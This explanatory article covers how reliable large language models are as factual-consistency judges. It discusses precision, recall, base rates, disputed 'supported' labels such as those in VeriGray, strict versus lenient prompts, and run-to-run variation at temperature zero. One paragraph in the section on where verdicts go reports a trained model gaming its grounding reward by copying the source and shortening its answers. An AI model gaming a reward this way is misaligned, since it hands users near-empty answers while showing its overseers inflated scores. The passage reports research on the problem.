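# How reliable large language models are as judges of factual consistency

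## What a factual-consistency judge does and how its errors are counted

A factual-consistency judge is a large language model prompted to decide whether a text agrees with a source. It might check a summary against the original article, or a search assistant's answer against the web pages the assistant retrieved. Language models write such texts fluently and mostly correctly, but they also add details that the source lacks, an error usually called hallucination. A person can catch these additions by comparing the two documents, but that takes time and money, so developers and researchers increasingly give the job to another model.

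In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) put the number of papers on language models as judges in the thousands, and argued that enthusiasm for these judges exceeded the evidence that their verdicts are sound. In much of that literature, a model chooses the better of two answers. A factual-consistency judge has the narrower task of checking one text against one source, and its verdict ought to be right or wrong.

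Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, included a miniature case in a prompt they wrote for judges at Google. The source has two sentences: "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits." The source supports the claim that apples are red. It contradicts the claim that bananas are green. On the claim that bananas are cheaper than apples it has nothing at all, since it never mentions prices. A judge should pass the claim about apples and flag the other two, a flag being a verdict that the source contradicts a claim or fails to support it. (The example also contains the sentence "Enjoy your fruit!", which asserts nothing and needs no source.)

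Factual consistency, also called faithfulness, means agreement with the source, whether or not the source is correct. A summary that repeats an article's mistake is therefore consistent. The judge should flag the claims that bananas are green and that they cost less than apples if the source doesn't support them, even though bananas are green before they ripen and cost less than apples in many shops.

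In practice the two are harder to distinguish. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had a model check answers to 160 heart-disease questions against four European clinical guidelines, then audited all 606 of its first-round flags by hand. Fifty of the flags were on claims that were correct according to some other source, and 37 were on claims that followed a different edition of the guideline. Whether those 87 flags count as errors depends on the purpose of the check.

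### From text to verdict

The judge first needs the source and the text to be checked. When the source is too long to include in full, a search step selects passages from it, and the judge receives only those. Masimov and colleagues gave their judge the five guideline passages most similar to each claim. If the search misses the passage that supports a claim, even an accurate judge will find no support for it.

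Many systems then split the text into claims, single statements that a judge can check one at a time. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a rule-based splitter that cut 916 answers into 7,926 claims, a little under nine per answer. A claim can still contain more than one statement. One of theirs was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the 15 years but not the date. Because the claim received a single verdict, a system that deleted flagged claims removed the supported statement along with the unsupported one.

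A judge can also check a summary without splitting it into claims. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on four sets of human-labelled summaries in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. On a scale where guessing scores 50, GPT-4o averaged 73.0 when it checked lists of claims, and 76.6 and 77.4 when it read whole summaries under two other prompts. Because the prompts also differed, we can't tell whether splitting caused the gap. *VERDI* (2026) describes an intermediate method in which one call to the model extracts the claims, checks each one and combines the results.

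The judge's instructions also define "supported". In one of their prompts, Jacovi and colleagues told the judge to be very strict, to treat a sentence as unsupported unless the source contained indisputable evidence, and to use world knowledge only where it was truly trivial. Another prompt writer could reasonably be more lenient, especially with claims that follow from the source plus general knowledge.

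The judge then produces its verdict, often with reasons. Jacovi and colleagues asked for a label on every sentence, a short rationale and, for some labels, an excerpt from the source. Mulakkayala and colleagues took a shortcut and read off the probabilities that their model gave to the words "Yes" and "No" as its answer. They computed

P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

and flagged every claim that scored below 0.5. They warned that this number is not a calibrated probability, so 0.8 need not mean that the source supports the claim eight times in ten.

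Last, the system combines the verdicts, and designs differ in how they do this. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses a strict rule that fails the whole answer for one bad claim. Google's current benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), also fails a response for one ungrounded claim, then averages the scores from two judge models. Other systems report the share of supported sentences. An answer with one invented sentence out of ten would score 90% by that measure and zero under the strict rule.

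### Where the verdicts go

Hallucination leaderboards are the most visible use of factual-consistency judges. The company Vectara runs one of the best known. It has each model summarise a fixed set of articles, scores every summary between 0 and 1, and counts anything below 0.5 as hallucinated. The scorer is a detector trained for this task, not a prompted model, but its errors need to be counted in the same way. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on Vectara's leaderboard of 22 October 2026.

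Retrieval systems also use judges, and a flag from the judge can trigger a change to the answer, so false flags can add errors. Masimov and colleagues found 49 genuine errors in their system's final answers, 17 of which came from the correction step itself. In some cases, the judge had flagged a correct claim and the rewriting model had made it wrong.

The third use is training. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that an automatic checker, again a specially trained one, classified as supported. The reward rose from 87 to 99, but the share of words copied straight from the source rose from 39% to 73%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The model had learned to score well by copying and writing very little, since a sentence copied from the source is almost always consistent with it.

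### False alarms, misses and the usual scores

To measure a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. A false alarm is a flag on something that the source supports. A miss is an unsupported or contradicted claim that the judge passes. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of their claims to human annotations, with these results:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
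| Humans found it unsupported | 1,035 (caught) | 171 (misses) | 1,206 |
| Humans found no fault | 1,549 (false alarms) | 4,166 (rightly passed) | 5,715 |
| Total | 2,584 | 4,337 | 6,921 |

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, here 1,035 of 2,584, or 40%. Recall is the share of bad claims that it catches, here 1,035 of 1,206, or 86%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good claims that it flags, here 1,549 of 5,715, or 27%.

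The judge's plain accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that are right, is 75%. A judge that passed every claim unread would have scored 83%, because most claims were good. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims passed. By that measure, the judge scores 79% and passing everything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Balanced accuracy can also hide a difference in strictness between two judges, because fewer misses can offset more false alarms in the average. Hobbs and Hinson compared their company's checking system with one of its component models on a sample of 2,992 claims. The system scored 80.0 and the component model 79.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the component model was stricter, meaning that it flagged claims more readily. It wrongly flagged 2.7 percentage points more of the supported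 claims and correctly flagged 2.0 points more of the unsupported ones.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after removing what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, the judge flags 37% of the claims and the humans fault 17%. Two raters flagging claims at random at those rates would still agree 58% of the time, mostly by passing the same claims, so the observed agreement of 75% gives a kappa of only 0.40. Masimov and colleagues compared two judge models and found almost the same raw agreement, 74%. The agreement expected by chance was only 48%, however, so kappa was higher, at 0.505. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate.

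All these figures treat a flag as the positive outcome, just as a medical test is positive when it finds disease. Many papers do the reverse. Jacovi and colleagues, like Hobbs and Hinson, count a text or claim that passes as positive, so their "false positive" is a miss in the sense used here. This choice can greatly change how accurate a judge appears. Cheng and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 320 human-rated responses and reported a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%, with "accurate" as positive. The judge flagged 75 responses, including 33 of the 68 that were inaccurate, so with a flag as positive its precision is 44% and its recall 49%.

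The term "miss rate" can be misread. Masimov and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.2%, which is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, not the share of wrong claims that were accepted. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the errors that the audit confirmed, so it missed most of them.

### Why a good judge can be wrong half the time

Suppose that a text contains 1,000 claims, 5% of them wrong, and that a judge catches 90% of the wrong claims and falsely flags 5% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 92.5%, which is excellent by current standards, since the best systems on the benchmark that Hobbs and Hinson used score about 79.5%. Yet the judge would catch 45 of the 50 wrong claims and also flag about 48 of the 950 correct ones, so roughly half of its flags would be wrong.

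Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so a judge that wrongly flags a small fraction of the correct claims can raise as many false alarms as it catches errors. If 20% of the claims were wrong, 82% of the same judge's flags would be right, and if 1% were wrong, 15% of its flags would be right. Precision measured on a benchmark with many errors is therefore a poor guide to the judge's precision on a text with few.

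*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how sharply the share of correct flags can fall when errors are rare. It tested models on detecting fabricated references, a related task that involves checking bibliographic details rather than checking claims against a source. GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of the fabricated references but also 41% of the genuine ones. About seven in ten of its flags were right on a test set where slightly more than half the references were fabricated. If only 2% were fabricated, the same rates would make one flag in 25 right. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer than half of the fabrications but wrongly flagged only 5% of the genuine references, so about one in six of its flags would be right at 2%. Someone who has to check every flag by hand might well prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though it misses more fabrications.

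The imbalance also distorts totals. The judge in the worked example flags about 93 claims in 1,000, so a leaderboard based on its verdicts would report an error rate of 9% when the true rate is 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) analyses this bias and shows how to correct for it with a sample of human labels.

The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of claims in a text. Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, all supported, and a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If these errors are independent, the judge flags nothing with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. The other 64% of the time, it flags at least one claim, and the summary fails under the strict combining rule. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per claim, the summary would still fail 18% of the time. Lowering that to 5% would require a rate of no more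 than about one false alarm per 390 supported claims.

Treating a judge's errors as independent is a simplification. A judge that misreads one passage may wrongly flag every claim that rests on it, which concentrates false alarms in fewer texts. The data from Mulakkayala and colleagues are roughly consistent with this. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 27% and nearly nine claims per answer would produce at least one flag in about 93% of clean answers. Their system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that human annotators had found clean. Those answers were probably harder to judge than most, since an earlier detector had already flagged each of them by mistake.

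## Where the line between supported and unsupported falls

To count false alarms and misses, researchers need a right answer for every claim, and some claims don't have one. A news report about the golfer Jack Nicklaus mentions that he first wore a green jacket in 1963 and received his sixth in 1986. A model summarised this by writing that Nicklaus had won the Masters Tournament six times. A reader who knows that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will find the summary fully supported, but a reader who doesn't know this won't see how the report supports it.

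Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, used this example to show that the task is underspecified, because guidelines often leave unclear how much general knowledge annotators may use. The summary makes an outside-knowledge claim, meaning one that the source supports only in combination with general knowledge. Whether a judge should flag it depends on how much general knowledge the people writing the guidelines choose to allow.

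Prompt writers draw this line in different places. Under a prompt reproduced in *FaithLens* (2025), the judge should accept a statement that the document strongly implies but doesn't state. The prompt in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) permits paraphrase and direct inference, but a true fact counts as hallucinated if only outside knowledge supports it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a judge that may use only the quoted guideline to assess clinical claims. If it can't decide between two verdicts, it must pick the one that gives the claim less credit. The Masters claim would probably pass under the first of these prompts and fail under the other two.

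Each rule suits some purpose. A doctor who sees a quotation beside a recommendation wants it to support the whole claim, but few readers of sports news would object to the mention of the Masters. Leaving the rule unstated causes problems. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports many conflicts between human annotators and models, and more among the adjudicators who reviewed them. It attributes these conflicts partly to different ideas of what a hallucination is. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection methods, accordingly treats a detector's score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark.

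A noticeable share of the items in existing benchmarks is disputable. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They manually reviewed the 344 items on which at least one model had disagreed with the official label and given reasons that looked sound. They found 159 of these ambiguous, or 9.1% of the collection. The true share could be higher, because they did not review the other items and had already removed many statements too vague to check.

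About a fifth of the ambiguous items depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. The rest mostly involved missing context, unclear wording or rounded numbers. In one of them, the bookmaker Paddy Power answered criticism of a tweet by saying it was a joke and that no offence was meant, and the summary stated that the company had apologised. Readers would disagree about whether that was an apology. Two of the strongest judges, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 85.3% of the clear items but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

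### The VeriGray categories

Ding and colleagues built VeriGray, a benchmark with a separate label for claims that rely on outside knowledge. Two graduate students used a decision tree to label 2,044 sentences from 412 model-written summaries. They first set aside sentences without factual content, such as an offer to tell the reader more. If the source alone supported a remaining sentence, they decided whether the support was explicit or required an inference. If it didn't, they checked whether the source contradicted the sentence and whether outside knowledge would supply the missing support. If neither applied, they labelled the sentence fabricated. When a sentence had several readings that led to different labels, they kept all the labels and called the sentence ambiguous.

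In the formal definitions, D is the source, E is world knowledge and s is the sentence. D ⊨ s means s follows logically from D, D ⊭ s means it doesn't, and ¬s is the negation of s. D ∪ E is the source and world knowledge combined.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | Source and summary both report that officials opened a jet's "black box" in Moscow on Friday |
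| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not explicitly supported | Eugene received the 2021 athletics championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had for 2007; the summary adds that this was not the first time |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | José Aldo is making the eighth defence of his title, against Conor McGregor; the summary makes it McGregor's eighth defence |
| Out-dependent | D ⊭ s, but D ∪ E ⊨ s | Six green jackets become six Masters wins |
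| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | Five holes-in-one in a day equalled a record; the summary credits the record to one player who made two |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different labels | A factory moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007"; the source supports that date for the protests but not for the move |

E does not include knowledge of language, so an annotator can treat "awarded" and "granted" as equivalent without going outside the source. The definitions also assume that D and E never conflict. Otherwise, the scheme would fail whenever a source contained a factual mistake, because anything follows logically from a contradiction.

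The out-dependent label is very broad because E has no upper limit. Any true statement follows from D and E together, even one that has nothing to do with the source. The earlier claim that bananas are cheaper than apples would be out-dependent if an annotator found a reliable page on fruit prices, even though the source never mentions prices. The Masters claim has the same label, but it restates something in the source, while the price claim adds new information. The label doesn't distinguish the two, though someone could sensibly want a judge to pass the Masters claim and flag the price claim.

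Other people can at least check the label, because annotators had to cite a reliable web page for every out-dependent sentence, and Ding and colleagues published the pages with the data.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that supplied VeriGray's source documents, has looser labels for the same middle ground. It calls a hallucination "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. That label depends partly on the reader's approval, while VeriGray's "out-dependent" depends on evidence that an annotator can produce. *FaithBench* calls a case "questionable" if the answer depends on whom you ask. This is broader than VeriGray's "ambiguous", which requires at least two readings that lead to different labels. For example, one "questionable" case turns a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes into "almost 3 hours",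 which has only one natural reading.

Bao and colleagues found these labels hard to apply consistently. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators that is read like Cohen's kappa, was 0.748 for the clear-cut labels. It fell to 0.58 when the researchers grouped benign cases with consistent ones and kept questionable cases separate. Ding and colleagues found individual labels that did not fit the definitions. For example, one source described the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. The earlier annotators had all marked this as consistent, although working out the year takes outside knowledge.

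### How many sentences the choice affects

In VeriGray, 61% of the sentences were explicitly supported and 13% implicitly supported. About 15% were unfaithful, most of them fabricated. Another 9% were "out-dependent", meaning that they relied on outside knowledge, and under 1% were ambiguous. Rejecting outside knowledge would therefore raise the share of sentences counted as unfaithful from about 15% to about 24%.

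Whether out-dependent and ambiguous sentences count as errors matters most for models that make few plain errors. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, so counting them all as errors would raise its error rate to 22%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was unfaithful in 32% of its sentences, so its summaries look poor under either rule. A leaderboard of the best models may therefore partly rank them by how much background knowledge they add.

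These shares come from a small set of documents that Bao and colleagues selected because automatic detectors disagreed about many of the documents' summaries. Ordinary documents may therefore produce fewer disputed sentences.

### How judges did on VeriGray

Ding and colleagues then tested language models as judges. Each judge received the source, the whole summary, one sentence from the summary and definitions of the labels, and had to choose a label for that sentence. Under the definitions, a sentence may be weaker or less certain than the source, but one that is stronger than the source counts as fabricated.

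For the main comparison, the researchers removed sentences that human annotators had labelled out-dependent, ambiguous or free of facts. They then counted a judge's verdict of "explicitly supported" or "implicitly supported" as a pass and any other verdict as a flag.

GPT-5 found 71.0% of the unfaithful sentences, and 69.8% of its flags were right. DeepSeek-V3 found only 21.3%, but 90.1% of its flags were right. The paper does not list false-alarm rates, but they follow from the definition of balanced accuracy:

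share of faithful sentences passed = 2 × balanced accuracy − share of unfaithful sentences flagged

For GPT-5 this gives 2 × 82.5 − 71.0 = 94.0, so it wrongly flagged about 6% of the faithful sentences. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives 2 × 60.4 − 21.3 = 99.5, so it wrongly flagged about 0.5%. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for the other prompted judges.

| Judge | Unfaithful sentences flagged | Flags that were right | Balanced accuracy | Faithful sentences flagged (derived) |
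|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 90.1% | 60.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.0% | 80.1% | 68.5% | 2.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 48.0% | 84.7% | 73.1% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.7% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 82.5% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 72.0% | 75.0% | 83.6% | 4.8% |

None of these judges flagged a large share of faithful sentences. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's errors were misses. GPT-5 wrongly flagged only 6% of faithful sentences, but these outnumbered unfaithful ones by about five to one, so its false alarms were about as numerous as its misses and made up three in ten of its flags. Some of these false alarms may be less serious, because the test counted one whenever GPT-5 labeled a faithful sentence out-dependent, which means only that the sentence needs outside knowledge. GPT-5's score may also be slightly inflated, since it was one of five models whose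 disagreements prompted the annotators to recheck their labels.

The comparison leaves out the sentences on which a strict judge and a lenient one would differ. In a separate breakdown that covers them, the judges mostly labelled out-dependent sentences as supported by the source, even though they had been given an "out-dependent" option with a definition. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may draw on their own knowledge without detecting it. For example, a judge may infer six Masters wins from an article that mentions six green jackets, as a golf fan would.

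On these summaries, language-model judges tended to be more lenient than the definitions in their prompt, which counts against a general claim that they are too strict. When GPT-5 could search the web pages that annotators had collected, it was right much more often when it labelled a sentence out-dependent, but it missed about as many out-dependent sentences as before.

A judge can still be useful if people act only on its most confident verdicts. Ding and colleagues tested this approach, called selective prediction, by treating the order of the labels as a scale of confidence. The system automatically clears sentences whose labels are high enough on the scale and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of sentences it clears, and selective risk is the share of cleared sentences that are hallucinated.

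Risk, the share of cleared sentences that were hallucinated, fell each time the cut-off rose, from "out-dependent" to "implicitly supported" to "explicitly supported". At the highest cut-off, GPT-5 with retrieval cleared over 60% of the sentences with a risk below 4%. In a batch of 1,000 sentences, a person would have to read about 400, and at most about 24 of the 600 cleared sentences would be hallucinated. The result depends on the summaries containing many near-paraphrases. The search corpus was also unusually convenient, because annotators had assembled it for the sentences that needed outside facts.

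### A strict rule or a judge's mistake

A judge that flags the Masters claim may be correctly following a strict rule. Whether the flag is a mistake depends on which rule the judge was supposed to apply.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) showed how much changing the rule can alter the apparent error rate. The task was to grade answers against short reference answers, not to check summaries against documents. Suppose the question is what colour the sky is, the reference answer is "blue", and a model answers that it is blue, specifically a shade called cerulean. The added detail is a hallucination under a strict rule, because the reference doesn't contain it, but the answer passes under a rule about factual correctness, because the detail is true.

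The researchers had the same judges grade the same 900 answers under both rules and compared the verdicts with human labels based on factual correctness. Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 (76%) of the 499 answers that the human annotator had accepted, compared with 76 (15%) under the correctness prompt. But under the correctness prompt it also missed 47 of the 401 answers the annotator had rejected, up from 4. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, the researchers varied the prompt layout and the rule independently, and the rule accounted for the improvement in agreement with the human labels.

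Those 381 flags are errors only if the goal is to measure factual correctness. Many were probably right under the strict rule, but nobody labelled the answers that way, so the exact number is unknown. Removing the extra details from a set of answers lowered the false-alarm rate under the strict prompt from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that true additions caused more than half of the supposed errors.

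Under the same strict prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged far fewer answers, 84 of the 499 by the human labels. But both models were instructed to flag anything the reference didn't support and to use no outside knowledge. If Opus passed true details that the reference lacked, it followed those instructions less closely than GPT-5.4 did. Which model made more mistakes therefore depends on whether mistakes are judged by the prompt or by the human labels.

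Judgments of summaries and other texts with longer sources shift in a similar way. Seo and colleagues ran their judges with two prompts. One told the judges to accept statements that the document strongly implies, while the other required every piece of information to be in the document and included nine worked examples. On the ambiguous items that depended on outside knowledge, o1 accepted 84% as supported under the lenient prompt and 53% under the strict one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 56% to 38%, and all nine other models tested with both prompts also accepted fewer. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only about 32 such items and the worked examples may have contributed. Even under the strict prompt, nine of the eleven models still accepted more than half of these items.

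Human labels can also be more lenient than the official rule. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) reviewed 78 sentences from summaries that people had marked as faithful. Five judges had all flagged each of these sentences, and the review confirmed 61 of them as real errors. Those 61 correct flags would have counted as false alarms under the original labels.

Other verdicts are mistakes under any reasonable reading of the instructions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference answers in question-answering tests with wrong ones and told judges to grade answers by the reference. Under that rule, an answer that matches the reference should pass even if it is false. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. Judges often rejected answers that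 matched the reference, apparently because the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

Outside knowledge can therefore lead a judge to pass a true claim that the source doesn't support, or to flag a false claim that the source does support. It may also lead a judge to reach a verdict without any relevant evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages. Their judging systems still decided 7% to 14% of the claims, possibly from memory.

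## Different verdicts from the same judge on repeated runs

A judge can flag a claim in one run and pass it in the next, even when the source, the prompt and the model stay the same. This is most likely on borderline claims, where the judge has no strong tendency either way.

The flip rate is how often two runs of the same judge on the same input give different verdicts. If a judge flags a claim with probability p and the runs are independent, then

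flip rate = 2p(1 − p)

because either run can be the one that flags. A judge that flags a borderline claim with probability 0.3 passes it in 70% of runs, which sounds fairly settled. Yet two runs disagree 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, close to the maximum of 50% for a coin toss.

### Sampling and temperature

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. Lower temperatures increase the chance of picking the most likely tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one.

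Suppose a judge gives "supported" a probability of 60% and "unsupported" 40% for a claim. It flags the claim in 40% of runs at temperature 1, in about 31% at temperature 0.5, and never at temperature zero. Judges that explain their reasoning before the verdict have many more chances to diverge between runs, since a different word early in the explanation can lead to a different conclusion.

### Variation at temperature zero

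Even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw, identical input often produces different outputs. This happens because computers store only a limited number of digits, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000, each 4 is rounded away and the result is 1000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010.

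Rounding makes results vary between runs only if the computer adds the numbers in a different order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the change in order to batch size. On a graphics processor, repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result, but calculating one row alone gives a different result from calculating it in a batch of 2,048.

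Servers that run language models process requests from many users in batches, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests can slightly change the numbers used to compute a judge's verdict. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason that nearly all such services give varying outputs at temperature zero. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation.

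These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems, in 12 configurations that differed in batch size and in the number and type of graphics processors. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but in another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers differed from that word on.

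One reasoning model's answers diverged at some point on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test with the usual 16-bit numbers, but on only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits. Most of the divergence had little effect on the overall score. Even with 16-bit numbers, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across configurations was only about one percentage point on that test, although it reached nine points on a harder test with 30 problems.

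Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition to parallel calculations finishing at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this, because the calculations a model normally uses to generate text don't depend on which one finishes first. Although they disagree about the mechanism, both found that batch size changes the results, and Yuan and colleagues also found that the number and type of processors do.

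The role of expert routing is less certain. Many large models contain sub-networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. If requests in the same batch compete for space in an expert, another user's request could change a token's route. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists routing, batching and hardware changes as possible causes of variation in commercial services, but could not tell them apart without access to the services' internals. Yuan and colleagues tested models without experts, so their results don't settle the question.

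People who run a judge on their own hardware can prevent much of this variation, but this slows the judge down. Using 32-bit numbers throughout doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues. Another option is to fix the order of addition for all batch sizes. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which this kind of deterministic mode cut the amount of text a system could process by up to 52%. *CoRun* (2026) describes a method that produced identical outputs in its tests on three large models, including DeepSeek-V3, and ran 15% to 324% faster than the fixed-order method. Customers of a commercial service usually can't control which of these methods is used.

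### How often verdicts change at temperature zero

Ayyagari, a researcher at Google, measured how much a judge's verdicts still vary at temperature zero when the model version doesn't change. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, and each judge repeated every comparison ten times on the same answers. The task was to choose the better of two answers, so the results may not carry over to checking a text against a source.

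On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts that gave 5,000 comparisons, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed 4.9% of the time. The rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AlpacaEval 2, another set of prompts, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%. Any change in verdict counted as a disagreement, including a change from a win to a tie.

Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons, so the 4.9% average disagreement between runs came entirely from the other 12.5%. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which is close to the rate expected if a judge flags a claim with probability 0.3 on each run. Few of these comparisons had only one differing verdict, and in about half of them, the less common verdict appeared in at least three of the ten runs.

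Gemini's ranking of the models varied much less between runs than its individual verdicts did. The top model and the members of the top three and top five were the same in every run, although two models in the middle of the AlpacaEval ranking swapped places in four of the ten runs. Sonnet 4.5's ranking was less stable. On Arena-Hard, more than half of all pairs of runs differed in which models made the top three.

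The total number of claims a judge flags can stay steady between runs even when many of its individual verdicts change. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 claims, flags each of 100 with probability 0.3, and never changes its verdict on the other 900. Two runs would disagree on about 42 claims. But the number of flags among those 100 claims would average 30, with a standard deviation of less than five, so the error rate on a leaderboard would typically move by about half a percentage point. The effect would be worse for a system that deletes flagged claims, because it would delete a noticeably different set each time.

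The true flip rates could be higher than Ayyagari's figures, because the cloud service may have returned some stored verdicts instead of running the judge again. Stored verdicts could also explain part of Haiku's lead. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the service accepted, and a larger one might have made it more or less stable.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared temperature zero with temperature 1 when models pick the better of two answers. Two older OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of answers, chosen to be close in quality, 50 times each at temperature 1 and ten times each at temperature zero. Yagubyan's "flip rate" is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, which is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. Lowering the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan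 also randomised the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flips may come from the order and not from chance.

### Repeated runs on factual checks

Two studies come closer to checking a text against a source. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three openly available models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. The summaries came from SummaC, a benchmark that combines six sets of human-labelled summaries. They ran each model three times at temperature 0.6 and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well its labels agreed across runs.

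| Judge | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Balanced accuracy, single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

An alpha of 0.79 doesn't mean that 21% of the verdicts changed. For two labels, the flip rate is roughly

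flip rate = (1 − alpha) × 2q(1 − q)

where q is the share of all summaries that the judge flags. The second factor can't exceed one half, so the flip rate was at most about 34% for Llama, 19% for DeepSeek and 11% for Qwen. If a judge flagged only a fifth of the summaries, the corresponding rates would be about 22%, 12% and 7%.

The prompt's instruction to count missing key points as inconsistencies may have added to the variation. A summary can leave out something important and still agree with its source. Every summary omits something, so the judges had to decide again in each run which omissions mattered. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding worked examples barely changed how often a judge gave the same verdict across runs.

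In Haldar and Hockenmaier's results, judges were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate with sampling turned off than in a single sampled run, which is no more than the normal variation between runs. This only weakly supports their conclusion that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate. The gap between a single run of either kind and a majority vote is larger.

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested more recent models as judges on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study. The judge received the study, or selected passages from it, and labelled the claim correct, incorrect or lacking enough information. Each judge ran three times per claim at a temperature of 0.1. The table gives the results for the more detailed of two prompts.

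| Judge | Evidence | Same verdict in all three runs | Verdicts of "incorrect" | Verdicts of "correct" (misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Full study | 72.6% | 74.6% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 | Passages | 95.2% | 69.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | Full study | 85.7% | 73.4% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Passages | 86.9% | 77.0% | 19.8% |
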